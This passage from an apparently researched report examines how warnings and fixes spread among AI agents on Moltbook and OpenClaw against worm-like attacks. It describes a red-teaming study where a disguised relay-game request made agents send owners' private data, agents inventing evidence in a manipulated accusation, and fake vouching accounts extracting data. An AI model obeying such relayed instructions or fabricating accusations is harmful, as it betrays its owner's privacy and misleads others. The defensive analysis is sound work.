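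Keyword matching can't distinguish good advice from bad. A post telling agents never to run unknown code counts as an instruction, and a reply agreeing that unknown code is risky counts as a correction. Some of the difference may therefore come from agents agreeing with each other about safety.

Even a genuine correction is only the first step of a defensive cascade. An agent that might have followed the instruction has to read the correction, act differently because of it, remember it and repeat it elsewhere. Manik and Wang had no data on what agents did afterwards, and other studies suggest that the chain usually breaks early:

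- According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, 91.4 per cent of authors never returned to their own threads, so most would never have seen a correction.
- In 85.6 per cent of conversations, no reply received a reply.
- No agent upvoted 97.3 per cent of comments, so votes did little to make useful warnings more visible.

Memory is another obstacle. Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, inspected OpenClaw's code and concluded that agents have no lasting social memory. Apparent learning from others mostly reflects the text in an agent's context at that moment. A warning may therefore influence an agent's next comment but be gone from its context by the next heartbeat.

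Some warnings attracted attention. Dube and colleagues quote an agent's January 30 post about a password-stealing program among 286 add-ons. Koi disclosed its findings two days later. In 10a Labs' data, the security of add-ons and other code was the third most common topic among posts with more than 50 comments. But the comments don't show whether any agent removed an add-on or decided not to install one.

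Agents also complained about the token spam that Papadopoulos and colleagues excluded, but there is no sign that the complaints reduced it. Feng and colleagues found that this campaign produced 57 per cent of all posts in their data, and 96 per cent on February 9. The complaints appeared in 51 communities, 30 of which had received no token posts. They may have spread from one community to another, or the agents may have seen the spam in a shared feed. There were only 305 complaints, against nearly 600,000 token posts.

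Moltbook's intervention was more effective against a different group of four accounts, which had been writing about a third of all comments. Li reports that their share fell to 0.5 per cent after the platform acted.

### The manifesto that other agents quoted

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a private platform where a warning seems to have spread further. More than 100 agents, each working for a person, posted in a forum, exchanged messages and traded goods. They woke every few minutes and had weeks of shared history when the researchers began to attack them. One attack was a request, disguised as a relay game, for each agent to send back its owner's private data and pass the request on. It reached all six agents in the test group and circulated for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached limits on how much they could do.

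A few agents began posting defensive content without any instruction to warn others. One frequently posted warnings about suspicious content, although its system prompt told it only to protect its owner's data. Another drew on discussion prompted by the attacks to write a privacy manifesto that became a top post. Other agents later echoed the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Some new agents adopted the same norms before encountering an attack.

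The shared language makes this stronger evidence than the replies on Moltbook, because it links a particular warning to later refusals. But Microsoft Research doesn't give refusal rates from before and after the manifesto, and it had no comparison group that hadn't seen it. Some agents might have refused anyway and only borrowed the wording. The manifesto also had the advantage of a prominent place in the forum, much like a message seeded at a network hub.

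A false warning spread on the same platform. The researchers manipulated one agent into accusing another of suspicious behaviour and nudged a few others to support the accusation. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of these agents invented further evidence. An agent that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes.

Asking other agents for confirmation did not reliably help. In another test, the attacker controlled three accounts that vouched for each other, and many agents gave them private information. Some refused, including one that wrote that several accounts agreeing with each other is not a credential.

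### How quickly fixes reach agents

In the AgentWorm projection, an outbreak on the most easily infected model nears its peak in seven or eight rounds. If each round were one 30-minute heartbeat, this would take about four hours.

Moltbook's instruction file can spread a warning fast enough to compete with an attack, because each agent receives new rules the next time it checks in. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared agents' behaviour before and after six changes to the site's instructions. Posting limits and content filters changed behaviour immediately, but agents ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the checklist. A warning would therefore work better as a required step than as general advice. The file can't reach OpenClaw agents that exchange messages only outside Moltbook.

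Fixes to OpenClaw take longer because owners have to install them. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes an early flaw that could give an attacker full control of an agent running any version before 2026.1.29. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 150 security advisories in the last 12 days of February, while developers were still merging fixes for the previous wave. By May 15, the total had reached 602, according to *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026). That is an average of nearly six a day since the end of January, so an owner who updated once a week could face about 40 new advisories between updates.

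There are no good figures for how quickly people who run OpenClaw update it. The closest data concern Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked five security flaws in publicly reachable copies. Only 0.43 to 2.90 per cent of the internet addresses with a vulnerable version later showed a fixed one, while 30 to 65 per cent disappeared from the data. Some of the missing copies may have been updated and moved to a new address, so the true update rate could be higher. But for each flaw, about 900 to 1,800 new addresses appeared with versions that lacked the fix.

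Removals from ClawHub fall in between. The drop from 627 malicious add-ons to 23 took at most 86 days. If the same fraction disappeared each day, half were gone after about 18 days, during which an agent on the default schedule wakes more than 800 times. Removal at that pace is fast enough to limit an attack that gains victims only through downloads, but far too slow to stop a worm that spreads to new agents at every heartbeat.
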